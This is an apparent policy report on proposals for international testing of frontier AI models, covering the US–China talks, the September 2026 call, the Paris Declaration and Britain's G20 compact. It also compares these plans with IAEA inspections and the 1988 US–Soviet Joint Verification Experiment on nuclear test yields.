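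According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold it back. Bucknall and colleagues similarly propose a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what information governments should share and with whom, which would fill the largest gap in the new channel. For evaluations, they suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, and with making tests more reliable, for example by detecting when test questions have leaked into training data.

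Bias would be an awkward topic for the US and Chinese governments in particular, for the same reason as censorship. A better topic would be test questions leaking into models' training data. Both governments have reason to want accurate scores, and they could study the problem using open-weight models and public tests.

Even a modest exchange may achieve nothing if officials treat it as a gesture. Harjani accepted that the governments could easily set up an alert system but questioned whether they would use it effectively, and the same doubt applies to testing. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure can lower the scientific quality of shared protocols, and that states and companies often use standards to advance their own interests. Bessent's promise in May to spread American practices and values around the world would give Chinese officials some reason to suspect the United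 States of doing this.

### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has announced an agreement on testing for that meeting. The leaders also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their trade truce, which they extended by only two months in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a tariff dispute in Miami could delay it.

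## Proposals for a standing international testing body

Talks between the United States and China leave out every other country. Most governments have no institute that could test frontier models and little influence over the companies that build them. In September 2026, the leaders of about 20 countries called for shared rules on testing and asked UN members to consider a new international institution.

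Other governments, companies and the UN have proposed different bodies. Some would set standards, and others would only study or discuss the risks. None has a guaranteed right to test a closed American or Chinese model.

### What the leaders asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the initiative. Støre explained his reasons to a news agency a few days before the launch, after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre argued that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

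Finnish President Stubb's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government published it the next day. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. The Finnish list has 20 countries and the Commission, and remained open to others.

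The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and evaluations they can trust. They also asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

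The call oddly asks companies for mandatory tests, though a company can't bind its competitors. Governments would have to pass the laws, and the two with authority over most of the leading developers did not sign. The call leaves open how much access testers need, including whether they would get a version of the model without safeguards. Its term "pre-deployment" is also ambiguous for a model that a company uses only internally.

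The request about "trusted evaluation" addresses a real gap. Kenya helped write and grade the International Network's joint tests, but Singapore ran them. A country without its own testers can read CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but the US government also uses those reports to promote American products. A Chinese institute's reports on American models would raise the same suspicion of bias. Reports from an international laboratory with staff from many countries might be easier to believe, which is one of the better arguments for creating one.

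The proposed institution is weaker than some news coverage suggested. Stanciuc's summary has it "verify compliance", but the call's own phrase is "enable verification", which could mean that it supplies methods while states do the checking. It would also convene meetings of states, but the call doesn't mention any power to stop a model.

Someone would also have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold. To hold the meeting before release, the institution would need timely access to the model or its test results, which only the developer could provide. The developer's home country might then dispute the result, and could reasonably do so if the score came from only a few tasks.

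### Who signed and who stayed out

Twelve of the 20 countries on the Finnish list are European or partly European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and presidents or prime ministers signed for the rest.

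The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* lists South Korea as another country that did not. The International Network therefore split evenly. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore supported the call, and the other five members did not.

France's absence stood out because so many of its neighbours had signed. Its AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented two days later, and Le Monde Informatique cautioned that not signing a text is different from opposing it. The American absence was unsurprising, since Trump rejects global rules on AI. China has proposed its own international AI organisation and may not have wanted to endorse another. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a plan for a global agreement in the same week and may have wanted to avoid commitments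 that would limit it.

The signatories could still act without the absentees by making independent testing a condition of selling a frontier model in their countries. Together they are a large market, so many companies would probably comply. But a company could instead stay out of those countries, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. A sales rule also would not stop an attacker from using the model in a country without one.

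In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed world leaders' calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency.

### From the Security Council to Paris

At a UN Security Council discussion of AI on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would slow down and called for national and international standards for frontier AI.

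On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the September call, but the declaration mentions that call favourably as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

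*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent took part in the meeting the day before his speech about exchanging testing practices with China. But the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The Paris text commits developers to less than the September call would. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could easily argue that what it already does is enough. National authorities, rather than a new international body, would set or recognise the safety standards. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

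The Paris text goes further in two respects. Developers promise to build mechanisms for restricting, pausing or shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, so the promise covers the period before release, which the September call may not. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. Sierra Leone could use such a repository without persuading any company to give it access. The declaration gives the International Network a role in making methods and results comparable, although the network has published no joint test since July 2025.

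CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It also sets no shared limits on risk. The softer wording probably helped win over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose models the testers most need to see. Leaving out an international institution may also have made it easier for Britain, France and Japan to sign.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham wants to use the G20, a forum for large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports his speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he promised to seek common principles and standards to ensure the "transparency and access" governments need. The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and they include all six large powers missing from the September call.

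On 30 November Burnham gave the planned agreement a name, the Manchester Compact. According to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands

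Independent checking is the guardrail most relevant to testing, but the announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts or how much access they would have. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That could make UK AISI something close to an international tester without a treaty, and it already has more experience with unreleased American models than any other foreign institute.

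UK AISI lost its early access this autumn at the White House's request, which makes it an unreliable basis for a global service. Its arrangements with developers may also limit what it can pass on to third countries.

Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In his UN speech he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). The partnership may help him in Washington, but Beijing could doubt that a defence partner of the United States would test Chinese models impartially.

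His model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). At Brown's London summit in April 2009, after the financial crash, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board. The board writes standards for banks and other financial firms and reviews how its members apply them, while national regulators supervise the firms. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its members include both American and Chinese authorities.

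An AI board of the same kind could agree on rules for running and reporting tests, then review whether each government's institute followed them. American and Chinese institutes would each keep testing their own country's models. Neither country would have to admit the other's inspectors, which makes this design easier to accept than a central laboratory. However, the financial board could build on regulators who already had the legal power to inspect banks. CAISI has no comparable power over AI companies and relies mostly on their consent. The G20 also set up the financial board in 2009 in response to losses that nearly all its members had just suffered.

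The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a compact or reduce it to general principles. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both countries' support. Enikos also mentions disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. Burnham hopes for a deal in 2027.

He has meanwhile built closer ties with the countries behind the September call. On 12 November, Britain and Norway issued a joint statement on AI cooperation, including security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

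Even under an agreement with real powers, the developer of a model that failed a test might not know how to make it safe. UK AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the developer could not fix the model, the remaining choice would be to restrict it or stop using it, and no G20 government has yet agreed to let others make that choice for its companies.

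### Designs led by the United States or by companies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort to set standards for AI systems that improve themselves. A practical argument for American leadership is that many of the most capable models come from American companies that already give CAISI deep access.

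A US-led body could rely on the same access if the companies agreed. In June, the US government used export controls to stop the distribution of Fable 5, which showed that it can act on a result it dislikes. It has no authority over Chinese laboratories, though, so the body could test only their open-weight models. Allies would also have to accept standards from a government that barred them from two models this year without warning, and China would have even less reason to accept them.

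*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch a standards body without any government by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support in the administration.

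The proposed body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA works because it has legal backing. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. Without government oversight, the AI version would lack this backing. A company that disliked an audit could leave and keep selling its model, unless customers or insurers required membership.

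Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out, and that Bill Gates has called self-regulation inadequate for AI. The companies could still help, since they control access to their own models and could give certified auditors the time and computing power that government testers often lack. Foreign governments might also trust an auditor's report more than a company's own if the company couldn't choose which findings to publish.

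### China's organisation and the UN's two bodies

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its stated aims were to coordinate AI governance and help developing countries share in the technology. China's initial proposal gave the organisation no inspectors and no right to examine anyone's models.

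On the same day, China published an action plan on global AI governance that called for a system of risk testing and evaluation and for sharing information about threats. Beijing is willing to mention testing in a document addressed to all countries, though its accounts of the talks with Washington have left it out. It may find the subject easier to discuss where it can help write the rules. But the United States is unlikely to give a Shanghai-based organisation access to an unreleased American model.

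In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, review existing research and report on it. The panel does not run tests or prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

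The United States opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026 it voted against the panel's members in the Assembly, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The panel could still help with testing by explaining why two institutes got different results, or by assessing whether a test measures what its makers intended. It would have to rely on what the institutes and test makers publish.

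The table compares the designs, apart from a US-led body.

| Design | Who would test | Whose models, and with what access | Authority | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Independent experts | Frontier models before release, with "sufficient access" | Companies' protocols, perhaps a UN institution later | States might meet |
| Paris Declaration | Independent experts | Signatory companies' models, where "appropriate" | National authorities and companies' promises | No agreed step, though developers promise shutdown mechanisms |
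| Manchester Compact | Independent experts | Frontier models, access still open | G20 consensus | No agreed step |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably auditors it certifies | Members' models, on terms they set | The companies themselves | No announced penalty |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | No testers named | No access specified | Member states | No step specified |
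| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody | None | UN General Assembly | Experts report, governments discuss |

The last column has the fewest entries. A government or company that promises to test commits itself to little unless it also accepts what will follow from a bad result.

### How far the atomic-agency comparison holds

Supporters of a stronger body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, argued that the world would probably need a similar agency for the most powerful AI. It would inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the same year that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

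The IAEA's right to inspect comes from agreements that states have signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use. A state first declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then check its records by counting and weighing items and taking samples. They also install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits.

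The agency treats a fixed amount of each kind of material as enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

These checks missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which binds only the states that accept it and lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and look for traces of undeclared work.

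The International Atomic Energy Agency has no police powers. If a state breaks its agreement with the agency, the agency's 35-member board can demand a remedy and report the case to the UN Security Council. The board did both in 1993, after North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

An AI agency would have a harder task than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers, including these two, from compulsory inspections. They voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian plants, but it doesn't inspect their weapons. If an AI agency reported the United States or China to the UN Security Council, that country could veto any action.

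AI inspectors would also have no stable quantity to measure. Eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same whoever measures them, but a model's score depends on the prompts, tools and token budget that testers use. Testers also have to replace their hacking exercises as models learn to solve them. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without changing the original, so inspectors could not tell from a model they had tested whether the company had since retrained a copy.

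The treaty also gave states without nuclear weapons benefits in return, including help with peaceful nuclear technology. Supporters of an AI agency could offer similar help, and the September call already warns against widening the gap between countries. Cheap access to tested models might well attract Kenya or Kazakhstan, but it would mean little to the United States or China, which have their own. Either of those two might want reliable information about the other's models, but could get it only by giving up some secrecy about its own.

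Altman and his co-authors had an answer to the problem of measurement. They suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which are physical and hard to hide on a large scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which China's standards committee begins its tier for advanced models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might average 40% of that in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer would need

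10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

A building with enough chips to train a large model uses tens of megawatts, so inspectors could plausibly find it. Finding it would help them decide where to test, but would tell them little about what any model trained there can do. Small sites would matter too, because a developer can add abilities later with far less computing, by distilling a stronger model or retraining an existing one.

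The co-authors also proposed building the agency in stages. Companies would adopt parts of its rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The IAEA gives this approach some support, since it opened in 1957, 13 years before the treaty obliged anyone to accept full checks. The Paris Declaration and the companies' planned authority could serve as similar early stages. A UN advisory body that considered an AI agency in 2024 also favoured waiting, though it thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew.

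The IAEA grew gradually, taking 40 years from its founding to reach the Additional Protocol. AI models change within months, so a testing body that developed at that pace would lack the access it needed for most of its early years. Voluntary stages also tend to stop when going further no longer serves members' interests. The IAEA is more useful as a model for procedure, because states could declare their largest training sites and models and let inspectors check the declarations. It offers little help in persuading the two leading powers to let inspectors in.

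### Testing open-weight models first

Without waiting for those two powers, a new body could download the leading open-weight models from both countries, run the same tests on each and publish the logs. The computing bill would be substantial for one small country but probably manageable if 20 shared it.

Chinese researchers have no way to check CAISI's private safety tests. An international laboratory could keep its test questions secret under rules that all its members had agreed to, and employ testers from several countries to review one another's scoring. Members would still have to trust the staff not to pass the questions to developers in their home countries.

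The laboratory's reports would come too late to stop a release and would mainly help governments and businesses decide which models to use and which attacks to prepare for. The laboratory would have no authority over closed models. But developers and governments later deciding whether to admit its testers could judge them by their published work.

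## The 1988 nuclear tests that Americans and Soviets measured together

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the blast. This Joint Verification Experiment is the closest precedent for two rivals testing a dangerous technology together. The two countries held it because they had argued for more than ten years about how accurately each could measure the other's explosions from abroad.

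### A limit that neither country ratified

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, which is the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators were told to draft the text with a blank for the yield limit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismometers abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest restricted American weapons designers the least. The limit took effect only in 1976, which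 gave them time to test the larger warheads they were planning.

Designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two countries agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for single explosions for industrial work such as excavation.

Both countries promised to respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaties until 1990. President Carter set them aside because he wanted to ban nuclear tests altogether. President Reagan opposed a complete ban and argued that the United States couldn't check Soviet compliance with the existing limit.

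### Estimating a yield from another continent

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away record them. Scientists calculate the magnitude M of the signal, then work out the yield q from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield. The United States had taken its values from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. So the same bomb produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who doesn't correct for this will overestimate its yield. The Nevada formula, for example, gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

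In 1976 US Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. A year later their scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet bombs. This caution reduced the risk of missing a real violation but made lawful tests look illegal. Jack Anderson's newspaper column *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban* (1982) reported at least 11 apparent violations since 1978, including a test with a likely yield of 350 kilotons. The Reagan administration then repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

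Others thought the correction had helped the Soviets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that within a year of the correction, the Soviets had nearly doubled their yields and again appeared to be over the limit.

The US Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. The office's report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best-estimate yields above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above it, and ordinary measurement error could explain both results. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded that the Soviet tests fitted the limit. Its finding is particularly convincing because a weapons laboratory had little reason to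 clear the Soviets. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for geology.

As a partial remedy, the treaty required each country to tell the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, which would have helped to determine the correction. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the United States would not ratify until it could measure yields better. The treaty also gave neither side a way to verify the yields it received.

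### The arithmetic of cheating

Seismologists describe the error in a yield estimate as a factor. With a factor of two, 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion fall between 75 and 300 kilotons (150 ÷ 2 and 150 × 2). With a factor of 1.3, they fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. The table gives the accuracy that officials and scientists claimed for each method in the late 1980s, according to Lamb's *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988).

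| Method | Claimed factor | Range for a true 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, as the US government used them | 2 | 75–300 |
| Distant seismometers, best methods | 1.5–1.6 | About 95–240 |
| Distant seismometers, after calibrating the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Cable near the bomb, at the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Cable near the bomb, in Nevada | 1.15 | 130–173 |

Part of the improvement comes from combining different kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an error factor K, their combined factor is

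F = K^(1/√n)

If three methods of estimating yield are each uncertain by a factor of two, combining them brings the uncertainty down to a factor of about 1.5. But this reduces only random error. If all three methods rely on wrong assumptions about the site's geology, they will all be wrong in the same direction, so scientists also need to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield.

A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. Testing at double the limit undetected would have been harder than this suggested, because a 300-kiloton explosion had only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. The chance of two such explosions both passing was one in 1,600.

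A country could hide smaller violations more easily, but not reliably. By the same arithmetic, a 200-kiloton test had about one chance in five of appearing legal when the error factor was two. The chance that five such tests would all appear legal was less than one in 2,000. An error factor of 1.3 would have cut the chance for a single test to about one in 60.

Any unbiased method, however accurate, will overestimate about half of the explosions conducted exactly at the 150-kiloton limit. The two governments therefore needed to decide how far above the limit an estimate had to be to count as evidence of a violation.

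### A cable beside the bomb

From 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions at the test site, and it came to favour a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface send pulses down the cable and time their return, which shows how much cable is left. A larger bomb drives the shock wave outwards faster, so analysts can estimate the yield from a few milliseconds of readings.

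American officials called this a direct measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb objected that both methods infer the yield from movement in the surrounding rock. The cable also has to be in exactly the right place. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in its distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The estimate also depends on which milliseconds of data the analyst uses. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, and a narrower one gave 60. Analysts knew from earlier tests in similar rock to use the narrower window, but they had no such experience in Kazakhstan. The claim that estimates at Soviet sites would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 was based on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole.

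### How the two sides set up the experiment

In April 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that the two countries try out their methods at each other's test sites, with each bringing its own bomb. The visitors would have known roughly what yield to expect from the bomb's design, and could have checked both methods against that estimate.

Under the final agreement, each host exploded its own bomb, so the visitors had no independent figure for the yield. The negotiators agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, but this made one form of the cable method the standard for judging the other methods.

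The two foreign ministers signed the 105-page agreement at the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988. On 28 June each side gave the other the yields of five past tests, along with seismic recordings and geological data. A senior US energy official told the Los Angeles Times (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*) that Americans had never seen Soviet yields before.

### Nevada, 17 August

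The American test, code-named Kearsarge, used a bomb buried about 616 metres under the desert. Press reports put its expected yield at about 140 kilotons. Forty-five Soviet staff worked at the site. Each country could run cables in both holes and use recordings from five distant seismic stations on each side.

The American cables measured about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the treaty limit. Soviet seismometers measured 140 kilotons, and the American seismic network's measurement reportedly matched that figure. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'", reproduced in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of foreign press reports. The State Department insisted that the test had complied with the limit.

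If the true yield was 140 kilotons, both cable readings were well within a factor of 1.3. But the State Department had claimed that the cable was accurate to within a factor of 1.15 in Nevada, which would allow readings up to 161 kilotons. Lamb calculated that if this was right, the odds against two such high readings were about 300 to one. The US Energy Department reportedly decided to settle the question by chemically analyzing the debris. A single test can't show which method is better in general, but the result didn't support the American view that only the cable was reliable.

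### Semipalatinsk, 14 September

The Soviets said they couldn't drill the holes as precisely as the Americans required, so the US Air Force flew in an American drilling rig and crew. It also carried 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment. The US delegation included 46 experts. The bomb exploded 642 metres down at eight in the morning, Moscow time, and the observers felt the shock four kilometres away. The chief American negotiator estimated that the two tests together cost the United States about $25 million. The Soviet side spent about 20 million roubles.

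Soviet officials announced only that the yield was between 100 and 150 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from two kinds of seismic wave. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to publish the official yield, or those of the five earlier Soviet tests, even though Moscow had given permission. The chief US negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to release the data. Either way, outside scientists couldn't use the official figures to check whether the US method was as accurate as Washington claimed.

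### How each side protected its secrets

Physics made joint measurement easier, because a cable outside the bomb can register the shock wave, which shows the size of the explosion but very little about the bomb's design. Neither side proposed letting the other analyse radioactive debris, the standard way for a country to measure its own tests, because debris can reveal how a bomb works.

An explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed recording of it would reveal information about the bomb's design. American engineers had built the CORRTEX recorder so that it would not record the pulse in detail. Visitors also needed to see the outside of the canister that held the bomb, since an unusual shape could distort the reading. The risk of this revealing secrets was small for ordinary bombs, but Lamb warned that even the outside could reveal information about some experimental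 weapons. The United States exploded the Nevada bomb only to demonstrate the methods.

The other precautions were ordinary security measures. At the Nevada site, an orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Another fence protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb, with signs warning that guards were authorised to use deadly force. The Soviet staff had to stay in the site's small town while the United States carried out six other tests.

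Each host could also search the visitors' belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates packed by a US official and two contractors. The State Department said the three would not go back. The experiment continued, probably because the agreement allowed such searches and neither government wanted to escalate the incident.

### Ratification, and an argument about motives

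On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive, and that it "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use". New verification protocols followed in June 1990. They allowed each country to use both seismic and cable measurements on the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate consented unanimously in September, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990.

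By then, there was little testing left for the treaties to limit. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, so Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. The method works only if the host announces a test and lets visitors drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, writing that some officials regarded these limitations "as virtues". The White House also rejected a plan for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

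Both men had a stake in the argument. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet site, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. But Gaffney, who warned against a test ban in the same article, had no reason to help their case. The technical evidence also supports them. Once the Soviet site was calibrated, distant seismometers were expected to be as accurate as the cable. One or two cable measurements could have provided that calibration, without sending dozens of foreign staff to the site for ten weeks before each large test.

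The dispute may not have delayed a full ban by much, because Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, wanted to keep testing and would probably have found other objections. The cable method also had political advantages. It brought inspectors onto both countries' most secret sites for the first time, and it gave an administration that distrusted seismology a treaty it could support. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was getting to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two countries' weapons laboratories later worked together.

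### What AI testers could copy

American and Chinese testers could do more than compare their scores on the same open-weight model. A stricter trial could borrow from the rejected Soviet idea of bringing one's own bomb. Each country could train a model to have an unusual but harmless skill, such as solving an invented kind of puzzle, and challenge the other's testers to find and measure it. The country that trained the model would know the answer in advance, and neither side would have to expose a commercial product.

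The dispute over geology suggests that a test developed on one country's models may mismeasure another's. For instance, GLM-5.2 scored lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use the Chinese developer's own prompt. The wrong prompt makes a model look weaker, whereas the wrong formula in Kazakhstan overstated the power of Soviet bombs.

Negotiators could also leave the limit blank until they had settled how to measure it. They would do well to settle the acceptable error at the same time, because a government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for more accuracy. The Reagan administration never explained why it needed measurements accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

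### Where the comparison fails

A bomb's yield doesn't depend on how it is measured, so when the cables and seismometers disagreed in Nevada, a third method could in principle show which was closer. A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries, and a later tester may always get a higher one with a better prompt or more computing. Governments could agree to treat the score from one fixed procedure as official, much as the 1988 negotiators agreed to accept one cable's reading. Results would then be comparable, but the model might still be able to do far more than its official score indicated.

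Repeated measurement would also be less effective at catching cheating with AI models than with nuclear bombs. The random error in measuring a nuclear explosion varied each time, so a state that exploded five illegal bombs could not expect to escape detection with all of them. A tester who gives a model too few tokens makes the same error on every attempt, so a hundred attempts may miss an ability that one attempt with more tokens would find.

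Secrets would also be harder to protect in joint AI tests. The cable recorded the force of an explosion without showing how the bomb worked, but a rival could use the same model answers that testers need as evidence to distill the model. Each superpower could also detect the other's large explosions from abroad without an agreement, whereas a closed AI model gives off no comparable signal while its developer tests it in private.

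The bombs and test sites also belonged to the two governments, which could open them by order, whereas closed American models belong to companies.

The 1988 experiment was quick by diplomatic standards. Both bombs had gone off nine months after the foreign ministers announced it. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so a joint trial on the same schedule would probably end with an outdated model. That would matter little if the aim was to compare the testers' methods, which was also the only purpose of the 1988 explosions.

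## Checking nuclear warheads without seeing their design

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the bombs worked. Inspectors checking that a country is dismantling its warheads have no explosion to measure. They have to establish that a sealed container holds a real warhead, while the owner has to keep the warhead's design secret. Governments that wanted to test a rival's unreleased AI model would face much the same conflict.

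US–Russian treaties have mostly avoided checking warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that they have largely limited missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, which are big enough to count. A treaty on stored warheads, or on destroying them, would require inspectors to identify the warheads themselves.

### From a detector to a green light

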